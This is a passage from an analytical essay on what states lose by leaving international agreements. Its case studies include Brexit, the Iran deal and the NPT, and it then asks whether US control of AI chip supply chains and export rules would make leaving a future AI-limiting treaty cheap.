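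This definition separates power from size. Ecuador has a small economy, but on this one subject it had other ways to get what it needed. The definition also implies that we mostly observe exits that do the leaving state little harm, since a government without alternatives complains and stays. Ecuador rejoined the convention in 2021 under a president who wanted foreign investment, so at least one of its governments came to think leaving had a cost.

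### Britain and the European Union

Britain has one of the world's largest economies, but it was the weaker party in its relationship with the European Union, which it left in January 2020. When it voted to leave in 2016, more than two-fifths of its exports went to the EU, while it bought less than a tenth of the other members' total exports, which include their sales to one another.

In a November 2025 working paper for the National Bureau of Economic Research, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that Brexit had reduced British GDP by 6 to 8 per cent by 2025. They compared Britain's growth with that of similar countries and checked the result against surveys of British firms with differing exposure to the EU. They also estimated that investment was 12 to 18 per cent lower than it would have been without Brexit. The government's forecaster, the Office for Budget Responsibility, assumes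 a smaller long-run loss of 4 per cent of productivity. Comparisons between countries may also capture the effects of unrelated British problems, so the forecaster's lower figure is a reasonable floor.

For an economy of about £3 trillion, a loss of 6 to 8 per cent is roughly £190–260 billion a year. The Leave campaign had said that membership cost £50 million a day, or about £18 billion a year. Even by that figure, the saving was no more than a tenth of the loss. A rich country with nuclear weapons and a permanent seat on the Security Council can therefore lose far more by leaving an agreement than North Korea did. This does not show that leaving was a mistake, because neither figure includes the value of control over immigration and lawmaking, which many Leave voters cared about most.

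Britain lost much of the benefit of the single market simply by leaving, because that benefit goes only to members and to countries that accept the market's rules. Economic agreements are therefore imperfect comparisons for the Iran deal, since Iran kept observing its limits for a year after the United States left. The cost of leaving is also much easier to estimate for trade than for security, so the measured cases are likely to be the ones where leaving was expensive.

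### Whether other states hold a grudge

The original sum of exit costs included worse terms in later agreements. Schmidt, in *Damaged Relations*, measured something close to this, namely whether other states joined fewer treaties with a country after it had left one.

He collected 74,255 ratifications of 2,579 multilateral treaties registered with the United Nations between 1945 and 2010. For each pair of states, he counted how many treaties one ratified in a given year that the other already belonged to. In 1975, for example, Canada ratified four treaties that the United States had already ratified. For each of the 222 cases in which a state was the first to leave a treaty that remained in force for others, he compared governments that belonged to the treaty with governments that did not.

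His illustration has seven states. State C leaves a treaty to which A and B also belong, while D, E, F and G belong to other treaties with C. The figures are the average number of treaties that each state joined with C:

| | Before C's exit | After C's exit | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the abandoned treaty (A, B) | 1.5 | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| Non-members (D, E, F, G) | 1.0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Difference between the two changes | | | −0.5 |

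Both groups joined fewer treaties with C, perhaps because governments were negotiating fewer treaties in general. The non-members' decline measures this general trend, and subtracting it from the members' decline leaves a fall of 0.5 attributable to the exit. This method, called difference-in-differences, works only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the exit, so Schmidt matched each member with up to five non-members that had similar trade, power and past cooperation with the leaver. He also repeated the analysis as if each exit had happened two years earlier, and found no decline before the real date.

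In the seven years after an exit, the remaining members ratified 7.9 per cent fewer treaties with the leaver than matched non-members did. For an average treaty with 25 members, that is about 29 fewer ratifications out of an expected 368. Non-members did not change their behaviour. Schmidt concludes that governments react to broken commitments they were part of and mostly ignore others. Exits from economic and security treaties also reduced cooperation on other subjects, much more than exits from human rights or environmental treaties did.

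Schmidt tested whether power protects a state that leaves, and found that cooperation declines more after exits by major powers. In those cases, even non-members seem to cooperate slightly less. He attributes this to publicity, since more governments take a public position when a great power leaves. This result is evidence against the view that dominant states escape all damage to their reputation.

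The finding suggests that dominant states lose more signatures, but it cannot show that they lose more of what they want. Major powers tend to leave more prominent treaties, and the test cannot fully separate the effect of the leaver's power from that of the treaty's importance. A count of ratifications also gives a minor fisheries protocol the same weight as a major trade pact. And a state that controls a chokepoint may need fewer treaties, because it can sometimes get by pressure what it would otherwise have to negotiate.

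The data also exclude the Iran deal, which dates from 2015 and was not a registered treaty. Schmidt still uses the deal as an illustration, because its other participants expressed disappointment in 2018 while Japan and Australia, which were not part of it, responded mildly. Only nine of the 222 exits in the data were from security treaties.

His main security case is France, which in 1966 pulled out of NATO's agreement on stationing troops. President Lyndon Johnson told his officials not to take revenge, but senior Americans and West Germans still pressed for harsher terms in the negotiations. The allies also used France's isolation to make progress on a trade round it had resisted. Their treaty-making with France recovered by 1972, two years after President de Gaulle's death. France lost influence for a few years, but its allies could hardly defend West Germany without also defending France,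 which lay behind it.

### Who wins concessions and who comes back

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026) count 387 withdrawals from international organisations between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year, in *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, a brief for the United Nations University. Their data cover organisations with members, a secretariat and regular meetings, not treaties in general. The states that leave tend to have declining power and preferences that have moved away from those of other members. A declining state expects to have less bargaining power later, so it has more reason than a rising state to force the issue now.

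In their account, leaving is usually a bargaining move. Governments carry out only about 10 per cent of their threats to leave. Strong states have more success with such threats. In 2018 Trump threatened to leave NATO, and other members increased their military spending faster. He also announced an exit from the Universal Postal Union, which coordinates international mail, and withdrew the notice after winning lower costs for the United States. Britain and Japan gained less. The EU gave Prime Minister David Cameron only modest changes before the 2016 referendum, and Japan left the International Whaling Commission after years of failing to end the commission's ban on commercial whaling.

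Weak states can sometimes win concessions too. Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger announced in January 2024 that they were leaving the Economic Community of West African States, which had suspended them after military coups. The following month the bloc lifted most of its sanctions on Niger, and when the three left a year later, it let their citizens keep travelling freely for the time being. Closing the borders would have hurt traders in neighbouring countries, and the three governments had turned to Russia for military help.

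About half of the states that leave an organisation later return. The United States rejoined six of the 12 that it left between 1919 and 2011. It has left and rejoined UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, twice, and its third departure takes effect on 31 December 2026. These returns suggest that membership had some value even for a dominant state, and that leaving has minor consequences because the other members take the leaver back.

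Weaker members can also return. The Seychelles quit a southern African bloc in 2003 because it was short of foreign currency and could not justify dues of $550,000, and it rejoined when its finances improved.

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2025), in *The Consequences of IO Withdrawal for Exiting States*, found that investors and risk analysts think less of a country after it leaves an international organisation, and that it is less likely to win an elected seat on the Security Council. Its material losses from leaving economic organisations are small on average. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas suggest that states leave when they expect to lose little or have a substitute, the same selection that Huikuri's argument implies. Brexit is therefore an outlier. The penalty in Council elections does not apply to the five permanent members, which include the United States and China.

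A great power's exit also affects the organisation it leaves. In an early draft titled *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas concluded that an organisation is more likely to collapse when several members leave, and more likely to survive when a regional hegemon leaves. The version they published in 2024, which covers 532 organisations, found that the risk of collapse rises significantly when founding members leave, but not when several members do. Exits by economically powerful states are still associated with survival, often because the organisation reforms or the state returns.

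That last result is weaker than it looks. Only five of the 51 organisations that lost a powerful member eventually died, and the size of the estimate suggests that almost none died within the following year, the period the model examines. With so few deaths, it is hard to say how much protection, if any, the exit gave. Individual cases are clearer. When the United States left the UN's industrial development agency in the 1990s, the agency lost a quarter of its budget, cut its staff and reorganised. Denmark and Switzerland promised extra money, and the agency survived, but the burden of the American exit fell on its employees and remaining members without Washington having to use a chokepoint.

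### Strength, a chokepoint or a protector

| Exit | What the others could withhold | What shielded the leaver | Cost of the exit itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Iran deal, 2018 | Little trade, and Iranian restraint only after a year | Control of access to dollars | Almost no trade; a disputed share of the 2026 war |
| North Korea, NPT, 2003 | Little, as Washington had already stopped the fuel | China's veto and the threat of war | Close to zero until the 2006 test |
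| Ecuador, arbitration convention, 2009 | Little, as other treaties covered investors | Alternatives to the convention | Small; it rejoined in 2021 |
| Britain, EU, 2020 | Easy access to its largest market | Nothing comparable | 4–8% of GDP |

Strength alone is a poor predictor of what a state loses by leaving in these cases. Britain is far stronger than North Korea or Ecuador, yet it lost the most. Relative strength is a better predictor, since Britain was weaker than the EU, but North Korea was weaker than nearly every state that wanted to restrain it and still lost less than Britain. The losses seem to depend first on how much the remaining members can withhold from the state that leaves, and Ecuador and North Korea had little left to lose.

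The cost of leaving also depends on whether other states can act together. China's protection best explains the timing of North Korea's losses. China blocked even a Security Council statement in 2003, softened sanctions for a decade, and then voted for measures that cut North Korea's exports by nine-tenths. Its change of policy followed new weapons tests and had nothing to do with the treaty.

The United States lost little by leaving the Iran deal because American companies had little business in Iran. Its hold on foreign banks, the chokepoint, therefore explains less about why it lost so little than the nearly-free view implies. But without that hold, European companies would have stayed in Iran, and Washington would have given up its seat in the deal for almost nothing. Many states, including poor ones, can leave an agreement without losing much. The chokepoint also let the United States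 impose heavy losses on a country that had kept its side of the agreement.

A state that controls a chokepoint is also more independent than one that relies on a protector. North Korea relied on China for protection and has since gained a second patron in Russia. In March 2024 Russia, which was buying North Korean shells for its war in Ukraine, vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored the sanctions. North Korea's protection still depends on the policies of China and Russia, and either could change its policy again.

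## Whether control of AI chips would make leaving an AI agreement cheap

The United States lost little trade by leaving the Iran deal, and its control of access to dollars let it impose heavy losses on others. It also has strong control over the supply of chips used to train and run advanced AI. As of December 2026, no binding international agreement limits how powerful AI systems may become, so any claim about the cost of leaving one is a projection from other cases. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI commits the countries that ratify it to protect human rights, but it sets no such limit, and a member can leave on three months' notice.

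Governments have begun to discuss going further. On 24 September 2026 Trump and Xi launched an official dialogue on AI at the White House but left their disputes over technology open, according to ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026). They also agreed to create a channel on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight of AI, independent checks, and disclosure of risks and incidents, which Britain will promote when it chairs the G20 in 2027. A government would lose almost nothing by leaving any of these, because so far they contain few commitments.

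### Who holds what in the chip supply chain

Nvidia, a Californian company, designs most AI chips, using software that comes mainly from two other American companies. Nvidia owns no chip factories, so Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes the chips. TSMC prints their finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML can build.

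Each processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed it data quickly. Only three companies dominate that market, SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States, according to *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. China's strongest position is in rare earths, metals used in many products, including the magnets inside chip-making machines. It refines more than 90 per cent of the world's supply, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

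| Step | Main holders | Approximate share |
|---|---|---|
| AI chip design | Nvidia and other US companies | Nvidia alone, about four-fifths or more |
| Design software | Synopsys and Cadence (US), Siemens EDA (German-owned) | About three-quarters |
| EUV lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) | All |
| Making the most advanced processors | TSMC (Taiwan) | About nine-tenths |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea) | About four-fifths; Micron has nearly all the rest |
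| Refining rare earths | China | Over nine-tenths |

The figures for design, software, fabrication and memory are rough industry estimates for 2025, and the memory shares in particular change from year to year.

A high share does not make a supplier irreplaceable. In 2023 the Chinese chipmaker SMIC made a 7-nanometre processor for a Huawei phone without any EUV machines. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* explains that SMIC used older lithography machines and split each complex pattern into several simpler exposures. TSMC had once done the same. The extra exposures slow production and waste more chips, so the Dutch monopoly raises China's costs, but China can still make some of these chips.

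### The foreign direct product rule, step by step

American law plainly covers chips that an American company designs and sells. To control what Taiwanese and Korean factories sell, the United States uses the foreign direct product rule, which applies US export controls to some goods made abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers the rule.

Suppose a factory in Taiwan makes an AI chip for a Singapore company whose parent is in Beijing. Under the version for advanced chips, set out in BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, the sale has to pass three tests:

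1. **Inputs.** The rule can apply if the chip is the direct product of listed American technology or software. It can also apply if the factory, or any piece of equipment essential to production, is itself such a product. Testing equipment counts. Almost every advanced factory uses American machines, so the chip meets this test.
2. **Output.** The chip must be on the US control list, which covers chips above certain levels of processing power. An AI chip for data centres usually is.
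3. **Destination.** The seller must know that the chip is going to a restricted country, or to a company anywhere in the world whose ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The Singapore company has such a parent.

The factory therefore needs a US licence, although the buyer, the seller and the chip are all outside the United States.

A stricter version of the rule applies to some companies on the Entity List, the American blacklist for exports. *Out of Control*, a comment in the Chicago Journal of International Law, traces how the United States dropped the output test for these companies in 2020, mainly to target Huawei. The rule then covered ordinary goods too. Seagate's hard disks were on no control list, but Seagate had coated them using machines derived from listed American technology. It sold them to Huawei from its plants in Asia, and in 2023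 it paid a $300 million penalty.

Washington extended the rule to chip-making equipment and memory in December 2024. Faegre Drinker (2024), an American law firm, noted that a foreign machine could now fall under US control if it contained a chip made with American-derived tools. CSIS explains that BIS used the same logic to stop Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron from selling high-bandwidth memory to China.

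Like secondary sanctions, the rule makes foreign firms enforce American policy on third countries. Unlike them, it applies only where there is an American link, so a Chinese factory that ran entirely on Chinese machines and software would be outside it. Repeated use of the rule gives foreign companies a reason to remove American tools from their factories. *Out of Control* lists this reluctance to rely on US technology among the rule's dangers, along with retaliation.

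### Chips compared with dollars

As with dollars, a few suppliers control access to chips, and a firm can lose more by being cut off than it earns from the forbidden customer. Suppose a Malaysian data-centre company earns $100 million a year renting computing power to Chinese customers, while its supply of new Nvidia chips is worth $1 billion a year to it. It will drop the Chinese customers once it thinks the risk of losing that supply exceeds 10 per cent. Total and the European banks made the same kind of calculation about doing business with Iran.

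The first difference is that chips keep working after delivery. A data centre that loses its supplier can go on running the chips it has, whereas a bank that loses its dollar accounts can't make its next dollar payment. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model on Nvidia H800 chips, which the United States did not restrict until October 2023, according to CSIS (2025). BIS partly accepts this limit. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* reports that, in guidance of 31 May 2026, BIS told data centres that may have received chips without a required licence that they did not have to stop using them for the time being.

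Owning chips protects a country only for a time, though. If it can buy no more while everyone else's computing power doubles each year, its computing power relative to theirs falls to a quarter of its starting level after two years and to about 3 per cent after five. A country that rents computing power abroad can lose it immediately, because the data centre can switch off its access. Renting chips therefore resembles using dollars much more than owning chips does.

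The United States can cut a foreign bank off from American banks on its own, but making AI chips also involves companies in several other states. The Dutch, Taiwanese or Korean government could refuse to cooperate with Washington. Such a refusal might have little effect, since these countries' companies depend on American parts and customers. The Dutch company ASML, for example, builds the light sources for its EUV machines in San Diego.

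American companies would also lose revenue by withholding chips. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers if 25 per cent of the proceeds went to the United States, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). This gave the US government itself a financial interest in the sales, whereas it had nothing comparable at stake in Iran.

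However, the loss of revenue depends on supply and demand. ABC News says demand for AI chips exceeds factories' capacity and memory supplies. While that lasts, Nvidia can sell most of the chips it withholds from one customer to others. If supply catches up, withholding chips will lose Nvidia more revenue.

Finally, China is building its own chips and obtaining American ones illegally, and it can stockpile them, which no country could do with access to dollars. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, as summarised in AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Assuming 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including its share of servers and cooling, that is about a million chips.

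### China's rare-earth controls of October 2025

A year before it joined the AI dialogue, China tested whether it could retaliate against American export controls. In April 2025, during a tariff dispute, it began requiring export licences for seven rare earths. On 30 September the United States published the Affiliates Rule, which extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least 50 per cent owned by listed firms. The rule threatened to bring tens of thousands more companies under the restrictions.

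Nine days later China's commerce ministry announced controls that closely resembled the American ones. Jones Day's *China Imposes Extraterritorial Export Control Measures Over Rare Earth Items* (2025) describes them as China's first controls on foreign-made goods, including a direct product rule and a 50 per cent rule for affiliates. MOFCOM's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), the main announcement, covered foreign goods whose magnets or chip-coating materials contained certain Chinese rare earths.

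China was threatening to use its control of rare earths to affect the whole supply chain. According to CMS's *China tightens export controls on rare earths*, a foreign product could need Chinese approval if controlled Chinese rare earths made up more than 0.1 per cent of its value. A European lithography machine worth €200 million would exceed that threshold with just over €200,000 of such materials, even if the manufacturer was selling it to an American factory. The ministry would decide case by case on exports for research into logic chips of 14 nanometres or below and memory chips of 256 layers or more, according to Thomson Reuters' *China expands export controls on rare earths, battery materials, and related technologies*.

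Most of the threatened controls never took effect. The extraterritorial part was due to begin on 1 December 2025, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). Trump responded by threatening an additional 100 per cent tariff, but he and Xi agreed on a truce at a summit in South Korea on 30 October. China suspended the October controls and the United States suspended the Affiliates Rule, both for a year.

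This is much better evidence for counter-leverage than anything Europe did in 2018. Three weeks after China announced the controls, the United States agreed to shelve a rule it had just issued. China had also shown that it was willing to use its chokepoint, which Europe had not shown over Iran. But both sides had made threats, and Washington may have wanted the truce for other reasons too, such as China's purchases of American farm goods.

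China's gains were limited. The main American controls on advanced chips stayed in force, and so did China's licences for the seven rare earths. Using the threat may also have weakened it, since it gave other countries a reason to build refineries.

The truce has continued through short extensions. On 9 November 2026 China extended its suspension by two months, to 10 January 2027 (AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026), and the United States extended its own to the same date (BIS, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls*, 2026). Each government can check almost at once whether the other has kept its word, and can restore its controls if it hasn't.

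### US chip policy in December 2026

American policy on chips has varied in strictness. In January 2026 BIS stopped presuming it would refuse licences to export H200-class chips to China and began reviewing applications case by case. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) attached conditions, including a cap on shipments to China at half the volume sold in the United States.

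A week after extending the truce, the administration went the other way and released a rule on renting chips. Chinese companies that could not buy the best Nvidia chips had been using them through data centres abroad, particularly in Southeast Asia. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains what changed when the rule took effect on 19 November:

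- Exporters need a licence to supply chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, the US measure of a chip's power, which is equivalent to about 760 H200s.
- Exports of advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand need a licence, unless the user is a qualifying company with an American parent.
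- Chinese chip designers will find it harder to have advanced chips made by foreign factories such as TSMC's.
- BIS formally withdrew most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and the Trump administration declined to enforce.

Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS has to threaten their future supply because it cannot switch off chips they already own.

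The new rule puts much of its cost on importing countries. Data-centre companies in Malaysia or Thailand have to apply for licences that American companies in the same countries may not need, and they could lose their Chinese customers. SemiAnalysis, as summarised by AIAIAI.FYI, counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies delayed or cancelled after the rule. Some of this business will probably go ahead later, and the total doesn't show how the loss is split between American suppliers and their foreign customers.

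The rule also divided the US government. BIS normally writes chip rules itself, but BIS (2026) said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written this one and directed its release. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* quotes Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, as concluding that the Commerce Department had resisted "to the bitter end". Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied Trump for looser controls. Agencies within a dominant state may disagree about restricting a chokepoint, and the companies that profit from it may try to keep it open.

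China has so far responded mildly. Its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026), but Xi welcomed Trump to Shenzhen on 18 November with unusual warmth, and the two promised more cooperation on AI. Ng reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) that the disputes over chips remained unresolved. Beijing then extended its suspension of curbs on exports of gallium, germanium and other minerals to the United States until 27 January 2027, according to Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026).

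China's leverage therefore seems to have kept Washington to its promise to suspend the Affiliates Rule without deterring a new restriction on a related subject. An AI agreement that limited training but did not cover chip exports could have the same problem.

### Three states in an AI agreement

Suppose three states agree to limit the training of very powerful AI systems. The chip holder controls most of the supply of advanced chips. The rival makes its own chips, which are worse but adequate. The importer buys its chips from the chip holder. The following yearly values are invented to show how the costs fall:

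- The chip holder and the rival each value the other's restraint at 30, because each fears what the other might build.
- The importer values the restraint of each of them at 10. Its own restraint is worth only 1 to each of the others, because it could not build much anyway.
- Observing the limits costs the chip holder and the rival 20 each, and the importer 2.
- Imported chips are worth 25 to the importer and 5 to the rival. The chip holder earns 2 from selling to each of them.

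If the importer leaves, the chip holder stops supplying it with chips. The importer saves 2 but loses 25, so leaving makes it 23 worse off. The other two stay in the agreement, and neither loses more than 3.

If the chip holder leaves, the rival leaves too. The chip holder saves 20 but loses the rival's restraint, worth 30, so it is 10 worse off. It can make the importer keep observing the limits by threatening to cut off its chips, but the importer's restraint is worth only 1. Without control of the chips, the chip holder would lose that too and be 11 worse off.

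If the rival leaves, the chip holder also leaves and stops selling it chips. The rival ends up 15 worse off, but only 5 of that comes from losing the chips.

| Who leaves | Cost to the chip holder | Cost to the rival | Cost to the importer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip holder | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Rival | 12 | 15 | 20 |
| Importer | 3 | 1 | 23 |

The importer loses heavily no matter which side leaves, much as Iran and the European exporters lost. But the chip holder also loses, because it cannot restore the rival's restraint by offering chips again. Once the rival has trained a powerful model, it can copy the model freely, and it would still know how to train one after a later agreement.

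A delayed response by the rival could hide this loss at first. If the rival kept to its limits for a year after the exit, as Iran did, the chip holder would gain 20 in the first year and lose 10 in each later year. It would be 10 ahead after two years, break even after three and be 20 behind after five. A government that judged its exit after two years would think it had been a success.

The result depends most on how much the chip holder fears the rival. If it values the rival's restraint at only 15, leaving brings it a yearly gain of 5. A state that believes it is far ahead might well value that restraint so low. Chip controls could make the belief true, since a rival with few chips can do less when unrestrained. Control of chips would reduce what the chip holder loses by leaving mainly by keeping the rival weak, and much less by frightening third countries.

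It is hard to say how much the controls hold China back. DeepSeek's results, the smuggled chips and SMIC's progress suggest that Chinese companies can do a lot despite them. But these companies would hardly have paid to rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia if Chinese chips had been good enough. The example also leaves out inspections. A country that controlled the chips and left the agreement would probably lose sight of its rival's data centres, as the United States lost sight of Iran's uranium, and might overestimate its own lead.

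### Notice periods

A dominant state can impose losses on others when it leaves an AI agreement, so the agreement might need terms that make leaving harder or slower. The most common such term is a notice period. In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group in Berkeley, published a draft treaty to prevent the creation of superintelligent AI. A member could leave on the same grounds as under the old arms control treaties, but it would have to give 12 months' notice. During that year it would have to cooperate with inspectors, who would certify that it could not build dangerous AI after leaving. Without that certificate, it would risk protective action by the remaining members, which could include force.

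In the example, requiring a year's notice removes the chip holder's free first year. Both sides keep to the limits until the notice expires and then leave together, so after five years the chip holder is 40 worse off instead of 20. This assumes that the chip holder keeps to the limits during the notice year, when it would have the strongest reason to cheat.

The Iran deal had no notice period for leaving, but a year's notice would probably not have helped European companies much. Companies and banks began to leave Iran within days of Trump's announcement, so notice would only have started the losses earlier. Governments would have had more time, but INSTEX, the European channel for trade with Iran, took nearly two years from the American exit to complete a transaction.

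The certificate in the Berkeley draft is a stronger idea because a state that left the treaty would not automatically be free to build. But its effect depends on whether the other members are willing to act against the state that leaves. They might act against the importer, but it is hard to imagine them bombing American data centres.

### Chips that the remaining members hold

Supplying states could also promise that members who keep to the limits will still receive chips if one supplier leaves. European governments in effect made Iran such a promise in 2018, but could not keep it because the United States could scare off the companies that held the goods. With chips, the foreign direct product rule would give the United States similar power over TSMC and Samsung.

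A reserve already delivered would be more reliable, because an importer with a year's supply of chips in its own warehouses could ignore the chip holder's threats for a year. The idea of letting Iran store its centrifuges, which negotiators discussed in Vienna, followed the same principle.

The United States could also leave the agreement for a year and, in the example, gain 2 in that first year instead of losing 23. The members could reduce the problem by holding the reserve jointly in several countries and releasing it only to states that inspectors found to be keeping the limits. They would still have to replace the reserve regularly, because chips become obsolete within a few years, and the host governments would have to resist American pressure to keep it locked.

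### Several states with an input that others need

If several members each controlled something the others needed, any member that left could lose its supplies from the others. Control of the chip supply chain already seems to be divided this way, since it depends on Dutch machines, Taiwanese factories, Korean memory and Chinese rare earths.

In 2018 the EU could not protect SWIFT from American threats, even though SWIFT is headquartered in Belgium. ASML depends on American components, Samsung and SK Hynix on American equipment and customers, and Taiwan on American weapons for its defence. The Dutch, South Korean and Taiwanese governments would likewise find it very difficult to withhold supplies from the United States if it left an AI agreement.

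China's rare earths are the only input in the chain that has clearly made Washington change course. China also owns or regulates the mines and refineries closely enough to enforce its decisions, and its May 2026 blocking order showed that it was prepared to punish companies for obeying American sanctions. Mutual dependence could therefore discourage both the United States and China from leaving, but it would do little for the importers unless China chose to defend them too.

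Dependence can also shrink, because each government knows that the other could cut it off and is trying to replace what it imports. An agreement that relied on this dependence would have to last while its members were working to reduce it.

### Ratification at home

Senate ratification alone would probably not have kept the United States in the Iran deal, since presidents can leave ratified treaties too. Since December 2023, however, a US law has barred the president from leaving NATO without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. Lawyers dispute whether Congress has the power to do this.

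A similar law might not have saved the Iran deal either. Republicans controlled both houses of Congress in May 2018, most of them opposed the deal, and Congress might well have authorised the exit. Such laws work best for agreements that both parties support, which presidents are also least likely to leave.

For an AI agreement, the promise to supply chips may be the weaker part. BIS makes these rules by regulation, under a law that lets it change them without notice or public comment. Importing countries faced one system in January 2025, its effective suspension in May and a new set of licences in November 2026. A promise of chips in exchange for restraint would be more reliable if Congress wrote it into law. Even then, a president could probably cut off supplies by declaring a national emergency, the same kind of power that most of the Iran sanctions rested on.
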